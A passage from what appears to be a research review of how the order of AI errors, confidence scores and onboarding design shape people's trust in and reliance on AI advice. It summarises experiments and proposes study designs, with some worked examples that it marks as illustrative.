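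The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. An unbiased learner who started from a Beta(2,2) prior and bid the expected winnings would have offered about $0.39, $0.32 and $0.25. The actual bids also fell as errors increased, but by less than half as much, which is consistent with conservative updating. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about their own ability could also have lowered the bids and reduced the differences between them.

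Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they are more surprising. Average bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, which was not a significant difference. Easy-task errors did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more, and they may have had a larger effect on people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The bids suggest that when people know about every failure, the difficulty of the task makes little difference. In ordinary use, failures on easy tasks may still put users off more because users are more likely to notice them.

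The experiment also randomly assigned participants to see the ten diagrams from roughly easiest to hardest or from hardest to easiest. Errors on easy diagrams therefore came early for the first group and late for the second, and the reverse was true for errors on hard diagrams. The published analysis adjusts for these differences but does not compare early errors with late ones. Other researchers could do so, because the data are public. A small effect would not be surprising, since everyone saw the error rate just before bidding, much as participants in Lu and Yin's second experiment learned the model's accuracy before the final block.

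### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments randomly varied both the order of errors and people's ability to recognise them. A decisive experiment could give novices a task such as identifying insects. All participants would see the same cases, with answers from an AI that is right about 70% of the time overall. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 90% for half of the participants and fall from 90% to 50% for the others. Researchers would tell only half of each group the right answer after every case. Everyone would then complete the same final set of cases without feedback, choosing between their own answer and the AI's with money at stake.

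If recognition is what matters, the order of the AI's successes and errors should affect reliance in the final block only among people who received feedback on the correct answers. An equally large effect without feedback would count against this idea. If order made no difference even with feedback, the entomologists' distrust would seem more likely to come from seeing 21 errors in a row, or from something about experts other than their ability to spot mistakes. The experiment could help separate these two explanations by adding a group of novices, randomly chosen to learn to identify the insects beforehand and given no feedback.

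Researchers could ask participants whether they think each answer is right before revealing whether it is. This would show which errors participants caught and which correct answers they mistook for errors. Researchers could then test whether reliance depends on when the AI actually made errors or on when participants thought it did.

The experiment would need roughly 800 people, about 200 in each of the four main groups, compared with 111 in the insect experiment. That would give it 80% power to detect the effect of feedback if order shifts reliance by 0.4 standard deviations with feedback and not at all without it.

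## What early errors do to the use of confidence scores

When an AI system shows a confidence score with each answer, an early error can change the user's view of how often the AI is right and of how much more reliable its high-scoring answers are than its low-scoring ones. A wrong answer marked 55% mainly affects the first judgment, but a wrong answer marked 95% also gives the user a reason to doubt the scores.

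### Overall trust and sensitivity to scores

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 at each of five calibrated confidence scores. One user accepts every answer marked 70% or higher. Another never looks at the scores and accepts 60% of the answers at random.

| Score | Share accepted by the user who follows scores | Share accepted by the user who ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
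| 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 100% | 60% |

Both users accept 60 answers, but 48 of the first user's are right, compared with about 42 of the second user's. A graph of acceptance rate against confidence score distinguishes them, because the first user's line jumps from zero to 100% at a score of 70%, while the second user's line is flat.

The height of such a line reflects how ready someone is to accept the AI's answers in general, and its slope reflects their sensitivity to the scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe people's beliefs with the same two quantities:

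log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the score, *v* is the user's belief that the answer is right, *b* is the user's overall trust and *w* is the user's sensitivity to scores. A user with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value, while one with *w* = 0 ignores the scores.

We can't tell from behaviour at a single score whether *b* or *w* has fallen. A user gives an answer marked 80% a 60% chance of being right if *b* drops to −1 and *w* stays at 1, or if *w* drops to 0.3 and *b* stays at 0. At lower scores the two cases differ. In the first, the user gives an answer marked 60% only a 36% chance. In the second, the user gives it a 53% chance and so hardly distinguishes it from one marked 80%.

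In Li and Steyvers's model, people revise both quantities after each answer, in proportion to how much the outcome surprised them:

change in *b* = step × (outcome − *v*)

change in *w* = step × (outcome − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The outcome is again 1 or 0. If a user starts by taking scores at face value and both steps are 0.2, a single answer has these effects:

| First answer | Belief about a later answer marked 90% | Belief about a later answer marked 30% |
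|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong, marked 90% | 76% | 33% |
| Right, marked 10% | 82% | 42% |
| Wrong, marked 10% | 91% | 29% |

The confident error narrows the gap between the two later answers from 60 points to 43. A right answer with a very low score narrows the gap about as much, even though it raises overall trust. But an error with a very low score slightly widens the gap, because the low score was accurate. In this model, early errors reduce the use of scores only if the scores failed to predict them.

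### Five confident errors in a row

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested the effect of a short run of misleading confidence scores. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 questions, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet 0 to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the answer was right. The researchers used ChatGPT to write trivia and mathematics questions with key information missing, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and the score was their only useful clue.

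On ordinary questions, the AI was right about 70% of the time. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers had scores between 20% and 55%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these scores calibrated, although answers marked 60% were always right, not right 60% of the time as the strict definition requires. Still, someone who learned the pattern could have used the scores to tell whether an answer was right about 91% of the time.

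The control group of 39 people saw only ordinary questions. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. This second group bet 5 cents on average and 78% of its bets were correct, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. After the five wrong answers, it earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2. The researchers compared each person's bets before and after the wrong answers and estimated that bets fell by 1.4 cents.

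People bet on their own verdicts about whether the AI was right, so a small bet did not necessarily mean low trust in the AI. Someone certain that the AI was wrong could bet the full 10 cents on that. The bets measured how sure people were that they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Because they had little besides the confidence score to go on, this is closer to sensitivity than to overall trust.

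Betting cautiously cost participants money. They stood to win or lose the same amount on each bet, so anyone who expected to be right more than half the time would have earned the most, on average, by betting all 10 cents. At 78% correct, always betting the full amount would have made 5.6 cents per question, more than the control group earned.

### Longer runs and other kinds of question

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. They measured earnings from the 19th question on, after the misleading run had ended for every group.

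| Confident errors | Earnings per question | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct verdicts up to question 40 | Correct verdicts after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
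| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error did not significantly reduce people's bets, but three did. Errors beyond the fifth did not reduce bets any further, although earnings kept falling because people became worse at judging whether the answers were correct.

After question 40, verdicts had partly recovered in the groups with five or more errors, while bets had hardly changed. The recovery may be smaller than it looks, because the earlier averages may include the misleading questions, and nine mistakes on them would be enough to lower an average of 92% to about 71%. The later figures don't have this problem, and in them the five-error group's verdicts were almost as good as the control group's. If bet size was unrelated to accuracy, smaller bets would account for about four-fifths of that group's late shortfall in earnings. People had largely relearned how to read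 the scores but were still reluctant to bet on their readings.

Forty people saw five right answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40% in place of the confident errors. Their bets fell significantly below the control group's, but by less than after confident errors. Their earnings suffered almost as much, at 4.2 cents per question. This group had seen the AI get five extra questions right in a row, so a user who tracked only its overall accuracy should have rated it more highly. The fall in bets is therefore good evidence that people were also learning about the scores.

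Doubt also spread from one type of question to the other. In two further groups of 31, the five confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, and the interface labelled each question's type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spread is reasonable when one system answers both types. The effect resembles the carry-over of beliefs between tasks in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

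### Persistence without a test of order

Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that five misleading scores are enough to affect trust in the long term. Their sessions averaged under seven minutes, so they observed the effect over many questions but only a few minutes.

The experiment also can't show a primacy effect, because the misleading run always began at question 11 and no group saw it near the end. The control group never saw it, so the two groups had different evidence, and even unbiased learners would have treated the AI differently afterwards depending on their group.

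Suppose such a learner keeps a separate tally for answers marked 70% or higher, starting from Beta(2,2). The first ten questions include about three of these answers, all correct. After the five confident errors, the learner estimates the accuracy of high-scoring answers at 5/12, or 0.42. The last 45 questions include about 12 more, all correct, which raises the estimate to 17/24, or 0.71. A learner in the control group sees about 16 high-scoring answers, all correct, and ends with an estimate of 18/20, or 0.90. The gap lasts until the end even though the learner gives early evidence no extra weight.

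Dhuliawala and colleagues predicted bets to within about 2.9 cents using only the current confidence score, and to within 2.0 cents when they added the person's history. They take this improvement as a sign that past interactions are key to trust. But the most useful part of the history was the person's average previous bet, which also reflects that some people bet more than others.

### Learning to correct misleading scores

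People can learn to correct for confidence scores that mislead in a consistent way. Li and Steyvers asked 200 people to watch moving dots in two colours, see which colour an AI picked as having more dots and its confidence score, and say whether the AI was right. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. Participants learned the supposed right answer after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time, and its scores were reasonable, too high, too low, or reversed so that wrong answers had higher scores.

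| Scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The fitted model suggests that participants at first thought an answer marked 50% was about 65% likely to be right. With the overconfident AI, the average estimates imply that people initially expected an answer to be right if its score was above roughly 25%, but by the end required a score of about 66%, not far from the ideal cut-off of 75%. Their overall trust had fallen sharply, but the AI's confident errors had made them more sensitive to its scores.

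Participants had much more trouble with reversed scores. In that group, 44% failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the others. Those who failed ended with a sensitivity close to zero, so they had stopped treating high scores as a sign that the AI was right but had not learned to treat them as a sign that it was wrong. Users who decide that the scores mean nothing may miss the useful information that even badly wrong scores can contain.

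These results conflict less with the betting experiment than they seem to. People's verdicts improved with feedback in both studies. The lasting damage in the betting experiment was that people bet less, and Li and Steyvers asked only for a verdict of right or wrong. Their AI also misled people in the same way throughout, whereas the AI in the betting experiment was reliable, then misleading, then reliable again. Participants in the betting experiment could not know whether the misleading scores would return, so they may have bet less as a precaution.

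Correcting scores may also be harder when people follow more than one source. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) had 60 people watch pairs of fictitious human advisers for 120 trials, with the right answer shown each time. In the main comparison, one adviser was calibrated and the other was equally accurate but overconfident or underconfident. Participants then chose between the two advisers in 60 disagreements, without feedback. If they had corrected for underconfidence, they would have followed an underconfident adviser even when that adviser was slightly less confident than the calibrated one, but their choices did not fit this prediction. They had still learned something about the advisers, because greater confidence gave an adviser more influence only if that adviser was also calibrated.

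People can change how they use an AI's confidence scores without reporting a change in trust. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 150 people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 others used repayment predictions to decide on loans. Calibrating the scores had little effect on reported trust or decisions. The researchers then exaggerated the calibrated scores to offset people's tendency to underrate high probabilities and overrate low ones. Decisions followed these scores more closely, but reported trust stayed about the same. Some participants saw similarly exaggerated scores with random outcomes, and their decisions followed the scores less closely, apparently because they had learned that the scores were of little use.

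### When people don't notice that scores are wrong

All this learning depends on feedback. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice miscalibrated scores without feedback. In their first experiment, 126 people identified photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

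After ten photographs without feedback, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one chose correctly, fewer than the third expected from random guessing. Most thought the scores were about right, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

The scores still influenced people's decisions over the next 30 photographs. On the researchers' measure, over-reliance was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Under-reliance was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one. The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while the overconfident and underconfident ones raised it by 7.2 and 6.5 points, respectively.

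A second experiment with another 126 people used the same AIs but told participants at the start whether the scores were too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback on the first ten photographs. About three-quarters of those with miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, over-reliance fell from 41% in the first experiment to 32%, but under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%. The gain in accuracy, 8.0 points, was not significantly larger than before. With the underconfident AI, neither kind of error changed significantly.

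Ideally, participants would have subtracted about ten points from each of the overconfident AI's scores and added about ten to each of the underconfident AI's. Instead, they lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores. Average trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment, falling from 5.2 to 4.4 for the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one. The second drop is especially odd because participants had been warned that this AI was better than its scores suggested. In Li and Steyvers's model, they should have raised their overall trust to make up for the low scores.

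The wording of the warnings may have contributed. They illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Participants also received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which changed their behaviour. Participants were recruited separately for the two experiments, so differences between the samples could have affected the comparison.

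Losing trust in an AI can lead people to reject its correct answers, even when every answer comes with a well-calibrated confidence score. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed 30 simulated patients with help from an AI that gave such scores. After each case, they learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses on the next case, compared with 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. These gaps may partly reflect stable differences between trusting and sceptical doctors, but they suggest that people do not judge each answer by its score alone.

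### Testing early against late misleading scores

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have given one group misleading confidence scores early and another group the same scores late. Recent experiments on the timing of AI errors, such as the blurred-photograph task by Pesenti and colleagues, do not include confidence scores.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues designed the experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* to avoid early errors. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles in the same order, with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. They kept wrong advice and misleading labels out of the first three puzzles to prevent "excessive distrust in the system". Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched its correctness, but by only 2 points when they were misleading. These results apply to people who first saw correct advice without misleading labels,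 and the experiment can't show whether the precaution was necessary.

The closest design is a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026). Half of the 26 participants saw confidence scores from two AI advisers. Some participants met a hard game early in the session, others later. The results cover how people changed strategy after winning or losing, but don't compare participants by when they met the hard game or whether they saw scores. With groups of five to eight people, such a comparison could have revealed only a very large effect. The researchers also varied the timing of the hard games rather than the timing of misleading scores.

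Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same 60 answers with feedback, including a block of ten in which five answers are right and five are wrong. Half of the participants would see confidence scores of 55% on the right answers in this block and 90% on the wrong ones. The other half would see the reverse. Within each half, the block would come near the start for some people and near the end for others. The AI's accuracy within the block would be the same for everyone, so researchers could separate the effect of misleading scores from the effect of errors.

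All participants would then see the same final block of 40 answers with a wide range of scores, and choose between their own answer and the AI's with money at stake. They would get no feedback on the first 20, to measure what they had learned earlier, and then get feedback on the last 20, to test whether any difference lasts. About 175 people in each of the four groups would give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between early and late misleading scores.

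Plotting acceptance against confidence score in the final block would show how the order of the misleading scores had affected people. A flatter line for people who saw those scores early than for people who saw them late would indicate a primacy effect on the use of scores, and the reverse would indicate a recency effect. Lines with the same slope but different heights would indicate that order had changed how much people trusted the AI in general, but not how they used the scores.

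## Whether choosing the order in onboarding improves final reliance

The organisers of a first training session can choose when people see an AI system fail, which nobody controls in ordinary use. They already know which of the system's answers are right, so they can open with its strengths, open with its weaknesses, or mix the two. The choice hardly matters if early errors affect opinions for only a few minutes, but if they affect whether people go on consulting and checking the system, a better order would be an easy way to improve reliance.

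### Three orders for the same ten examples

Suppose a session has ten examples, seven right and three wrong, and the user learns the outcome of each. In the mixed order, the errors come third, sixth and ninth. An unbiased learner who starts from Beta(2,2) would expect the following accuracy:

| Examples seen | Strengths first | Weaknesses first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
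| 5 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best argument for showing strengths first is that it gives new users a reason to keep consulting the AI. Those who do will see enough of its answers to judge it fairly, which protects them from the hot stove effect. The danger is over-reliance, because a user who has stopped checking by the eighth example may miss all three errors. Strong-first participants in the kitchen experiment did make more mistakes.

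Showing weaknesses first makes more sense when accepting a wrong answer can cause serious harm, as when a pharmacist uses an AI to check doses. Users learn to check the AI's answers before they get into the habit of accepting them. But they may give up on a useful system or, like the participants who saw the weaknesses first in the kitchen experiment, underestimate what it does well.

With the mixed order, the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy stays between 0.57 and 0.67 throughout, so someone who loses interest halfway still has a roughly correct estimate. Shuffling the examples would not guarantee this, because three users in ten would see an error first and one in 15 would start with two errors. A mixed order can also hide the pattern in the errors. Users may learn that the AI is right about two-thirds of the time without learning which cases it gets right, and then accept its answers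 to hard cases and reject its answers to easy ones.

The blurred-photograph experiment is a rough test of mixing, because one group's model was equally accurate in both halves of the session. When the model misplaced its box on a difficult photograph, that group followed it as closely as the strong-first group did. Pesenti and colleagues also found that participants' own boxes covered an average of 75% of each face in the mixed group and 76% in the other two, so mixing brought no visible benefit.

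### Leading with strengths and explaining some errors

Nourani and colleagues (2021) advise designers to choose an order according to their priorities. Designers who most want users to understand what the AI does well can show its strengths early and accept that users will make some extra mistakes. Those who most want to prevent user mistakes can show more of the AI's errors early and accept that users will underrate the system.

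For designers who want both, they recommend leading with strengths, occasionally showing an error, and explaining why it happened. Explanations of errors should differ from those of correct answers so that users notice them. Designers can do this only in guided training, where they know in advance which answers are wrong.

The kitchen experiment did not test this mixture. It also did not test explanations of known errors, because participants saw the same kind of explanation whether the model was right or wrong.

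Whether a mix of successes and failures works probably depends on how the failures are explained. Users who learn that the model confuses pineapple with other yellow food can predict where it will fail next, whereas users who learn only that it sometimes makes mistakes may treat each error as an exception and rely on the system as much as before.

### An exercise in finding the AI's mistakes

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) came closer to testing an onboarding order. It asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, participants answered, saw the AI's answer with ten highlighted words as an explanation, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews, worked through another eight, and then judged ten more. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten.

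For most participants, the middle eight reviews were a debugging exercise. He and colleagues hoped it would teach participants that the AI's answers and highlights could both be wrong. Participants corrected the highlights and said whether the AI's answer was right. They then learned whether the answer was right and which corrections they had missed. The AI was right about four of the eight reviews, and two of its right answers and two of its wrong ones came with helpful highlights.

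| Group | People | Order of the eight reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths first | 60 | Right answers, then wrong ones; within each, helpful highlights first |
| Weaknesses first | 58 | The exact reverse |
| Random | 59 | Shuffled |
| Control | 57 | Same reviews, but no exercise or feedback |

The exercise did not improve appropriate reliance. Across the three groups that did it, accuracy fell from 67% on the first ten reviews to 63% on the last ten, although accepting every AI answer would have given 80%. The order of the exercise did not significantly affect reliance on the last ten reviews or the change in reliance since the first ten.

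He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people who saw the weaknesses first were more inclined to under-use the AI, and they advise designers to avoid a bad first impression. Their evidence is the larger fall in that group's reliance:

| Measure | All three orders, before → after | Weaknesses first, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 68% → 66% | 71% → 66% |
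| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% → 28% | 39% → 29% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

The weaknesses-first group fell further mainly because it was already higher before anyone did the exercise. An onboarding order should improve final reliance, and this group's final figures are almost the same as the average for all three orders.

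Participants also estimated how many of the AI's last ten answers had been right. The weaknesses-first group's average estimate fell from 6.0 before the exercise to 5.6 after it, while the strengths-first group's rose from 5.9 to 6.1. The difference between the final estimates could easily be due to chance. Both were well below the true figure of eight, but the published averages imply an even lower final estimate, about 5.5, in the control group, which had not done the exercise. Seeing the weaknesses early was therefore probably not the main reason the weaknesses-first group underestimated the AI.

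The choice of examples may have mattered more than their order. For the exercise, He and colleagues chose eight reviews on which the AI was only 50% accurate, to encourage a critical attitude without revealing its accuracy on the test reviews. But participants learned whether the AI was right only during the exercise, so anyone who took those reviews as typical would have expected it to be right about half the time, whatever the order.

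On the last ten reviews, 14 people in the strengths-first group performed about as well as the AI or better without accepting all its answers, compared with 9 in each of the other exercise groups and 11 in the control group. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. But only the strengths-first group became significantly worse at estimating how many reviews they had judged correctly.

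With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more between two orders. Participants had already used the AI on ten reviews before the exercise, so it was not their first impression of the AI. Sessions averaged 51 minutes instead of the expected 30, so tiredness could explain some of the fall in accuracy.

### What people hear before the first example

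Users can form an impression of an AI before they see any of its answers. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students a practice job interview and later showed them ratings of how concise and how anxious their answers were. The students thought an AI had produced the ratings, but researchers had rated the answers by hand. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta AI had built an advanced one, trained on 63 million news articles and then on interview transcripts. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing.

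The students then rated their own interview answers with the system's ratings in view. Those who had read about the advanced model gave ratings closer to the system's (p = 0.007). On answers they had already rated before reading the description, they also moved further towards the system's ratings than the other group did (p = 0.004). They agreed more with the system's written advice and were more willing to follow it, although these two differences would not remain significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

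Chu and colleagues varied the description, not the order of good and bad outputs. All the feedback was of reasonable quality, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the impressive description would have led people to accept bad advice. The results suggest that an impressive description could offset a weak first example or add to the effect of a strong one. Researchers who compare orders should therefore give every group the same description.

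A description of weaknesses can also make people too careful. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people carried out a simulated surveillance mission with an AI teammate. Beforehand, some read about the AI, some practised with it, and some had no preparation. Those who read about it were the quickest to adopt sophisticated strategies, and they found it especially useful to learn how the AI's strengths and weaknesses compared with their own. But they also avoided risks they needed to take to score highly. An organiser who describes the AI's weaknesses and then opens with examples of them could make people even more cautious.

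### Correcting a bad start later

Organisers don't have to get the order exactly right if the system can help users whose trust has become too low or too high. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this kind of help in their diagnosis task for doctors and with members of the public answering science questions. They used each person's latest trust rating, from 0 to 10, to decide what to show with the AI's next answer.

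When trust was below 5, participants saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. Compared with showing no explanations, this reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13 to 31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10 to 19%. In another experiment, when trust was above 8, participants saw reasons the answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. Showing either kind of explanation every time was less useful, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

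A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the science questions. With explanations matched to trust, under-reliance at low trust was 44%, compared with 65% without them, and over-reliance at high trust was 42%, compared with 56%.

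These comparisons may be biased because the explanations could change a person's later trust, and so change which people and cases counted as low-trust or high-trust from then on. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but did not randomize the moments they compared. The order of good and bad answers also varied only by chance, so the experiments do not establish that the explanations can repair the effects of a weak start.

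Participants also had to look at the AI's answer to every question. Outside an experiment, someone who has closed the tool after three errors will never see a supporting explanation. And most systems have no measure of how much their users trust them. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the course of a session, and the best estimates correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings.

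High trust isn't always a problem. A trust rating of 9 out of 10 may be reasonable for a system that is right 95% of the time, and a user who constantly saw arguments against its answers might start rejecting correct answers. It would be better to intervene when trust doesn't match the system's accuracy on the kind of case at hand, which requires a good estimate of that accuracy.

### When equal reliance hides different mistakes

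Two onboarding orders can lead to very different decisions even when people accept the AI's answers equally often afterwards. A company that compares the orders only by counting acceptances could miss this difference.

Suppose an AI tool checks whether expense claims follow company policy. In a test of 100 claims, it is right about 54 of the 60 domestic claims and 16 of the 40 foreign ones, or 70 in total. After a weaknesses-first session, 40% of users reject all its answers and the other 60% accept them all. After a mixed session, every user has noticed that the errors involve foreign claims, so they accept the tool's answers about domestic claims and reject the rest.

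| | Weaknesses first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 60% | 60% |
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 60% | 20% |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 40% | 23% |
| Correct final decisions | 54% | 78% |

Each claim either follows the policy or doesn't, so users who reject a wrong answer end up with the right one. The mixed group does better than the tool alone, and the weaknesses-first group does much worse. These figures are invented, and a different mixed session might have taught people nothing about foreign claims.

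If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *U* is the rate of under-reliance and *O* is the rate of over-reliance, then

share of answers accepted = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*

If two groups see the same cases and accept the same share of the AI's answers, the group with more over-reliance must also have more under-reliance. An onboarding order can therefore reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other only if it also changes how often people accept the AI's answers.

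When there is such a trade-off, the better order depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that in another test with 70 right and 30 wrong answers, people who saw strengths first reject 5 right answers and accept 20 wrong ones, while people who saw weaknesses first reject 25 right answers and accept 6 wrong ones. Showing strengths first leads to fewer mistakes, 25 against 31. But showing weaknesses first is better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

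### Judging an order on new cases after a delay

Trust at the end of onboarding is a poor predictor of later reliance. In the hotel-review experiment, participants became less likely to switch to the AI's correct answers, but their trust scores did not change significantly. In the interview experiment, the description changed how closely people followed the system without significantly changing their reported trust.

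Judging orders by a final trust rating can also lead an organiser to choose the wrong one. If users moved their belief 20% of the way towards each outcome in the ten examples from the start of this section, they would finish at 0.84 with the weaknesses first, 0.66 with the examples mixed, and 0.46 with the strengths first. An organiser who wanted high trust would therefore show the weaknesses first. But after everyone saw the same ten further answers, the gap between the highest and lowest beliefs would shrink from 0.39 to 0.04.

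Performance at the end of training can also mislead because it may not last. *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026), a small experiment on learning chest compressions, compared full visual and physical guidance throughout training with guidance that was gradually withdrawn. The fully guided group was more accurate immediately afterwards, but the other group did better in a later test without guidance. An onboarding order might likewise produce good decisions while the examples are fresh but teach little that users retain.

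The test should use new cases, because people may remember which of the original examples the AI got wrong. The AI's error rate on these cases should match the rate users will see at work, and researchers should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Participants should get no feedback during the test, because they would learn from it, which could erase the difference the researchers want to measure.

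*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before the final test, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at work. Its protocol removes the AI from that test to measure what people have learned to do without it. A test of onboarding has to keep the AI available because it measures when people use it. An immediate test also gives people practice, so some participants should take only the delayed test.

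How people practise may matter as much as the delay. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites evidence that learning carries over better when the test requires the same kind of thinking as the practice. This could help explain the disappointing hotel-review exercise, where people spent much of their effort correcting highlighted words and then had to decide whose answer to accept. Onboarding examples would match later use more closely if people had to accept or reject each answer before learning whether it was right.

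Researchers also need to count the people who stop using the AI. If more of the weaknesses-first group give up on the tool and skip the follow-up, analyzing only those who return will make that order look better than it is. The delayed test should let participants ignore the AI, and the results should include their decisions whether or not they use it.

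## Whether the effects last beyond one session

Researchers have often described an effect as lasting when it persisted to the end of a single session. On average, participants took less than seven minutes to answer the 60 questions in the betting experiment, about 20 minutes for the kitchen policies and about 51 minutes for the hotel reviews. The house-hunting experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues was unusual because it lasted a week.

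*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI advice test an intervention within one session, so they cannot show whether its effects persist. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm.

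Most longer studies have addressed other questions. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers used an AI scheduling tool for seven days within a two-week period while researchers measured their trust. The study was designed to test how showing the uncertainty in the tool's estimates affects trust, not whether a bad first day does.

### What could weaken or preserve a first impression

New evidence should dilute an early impression. Suppose two unbiased learners start from a Beta(2,2) prior and each see ten answers from an AI in their first week. One sees three right answers and the other sees seven. After that, both see the same answers, 70% of which are right.

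| Further answers seen | Expected accuracy after a bad first week | Expected accuracy after a good first week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 120 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Someone who uses the AI several times a day would reach the last row within weeks. Forgetting could speed this up, although people may forget the particular mistakes and still remember deciding that the tool was no good. People who know the model has been updated also have a reason to set old evidence aside.

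Disuse, by contrast, makes a bad first impression last. If the person with the bad first week avoids the AI and sees only three more answers, all correct, they still expect it to be right only 47% of the time. A habit of using or avoiding the AI can also continue after the opinion that started it has changed.

A good first impression might last because people lose the ability to correct it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance* points out that AI support can improve people's performance while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. Someone who stopped checking the AI's answers after a good first week could become less able to spot the errors that should change their mind.

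Colleagues can also affect how long an early impression lasts. *Algorithm Aversion*, a large field study, examined why many ridesharing drivers ignored an algorithm meant to help them choose better locations. The two important factors were the drivers' own experience in similar situations and herding, or following what other drivers do. A team that went through the same bad launch might keep its low opinion of a tool for years, while colleagues with better experiences might talk a newcomer out of a low opinion formed in a bad first week.

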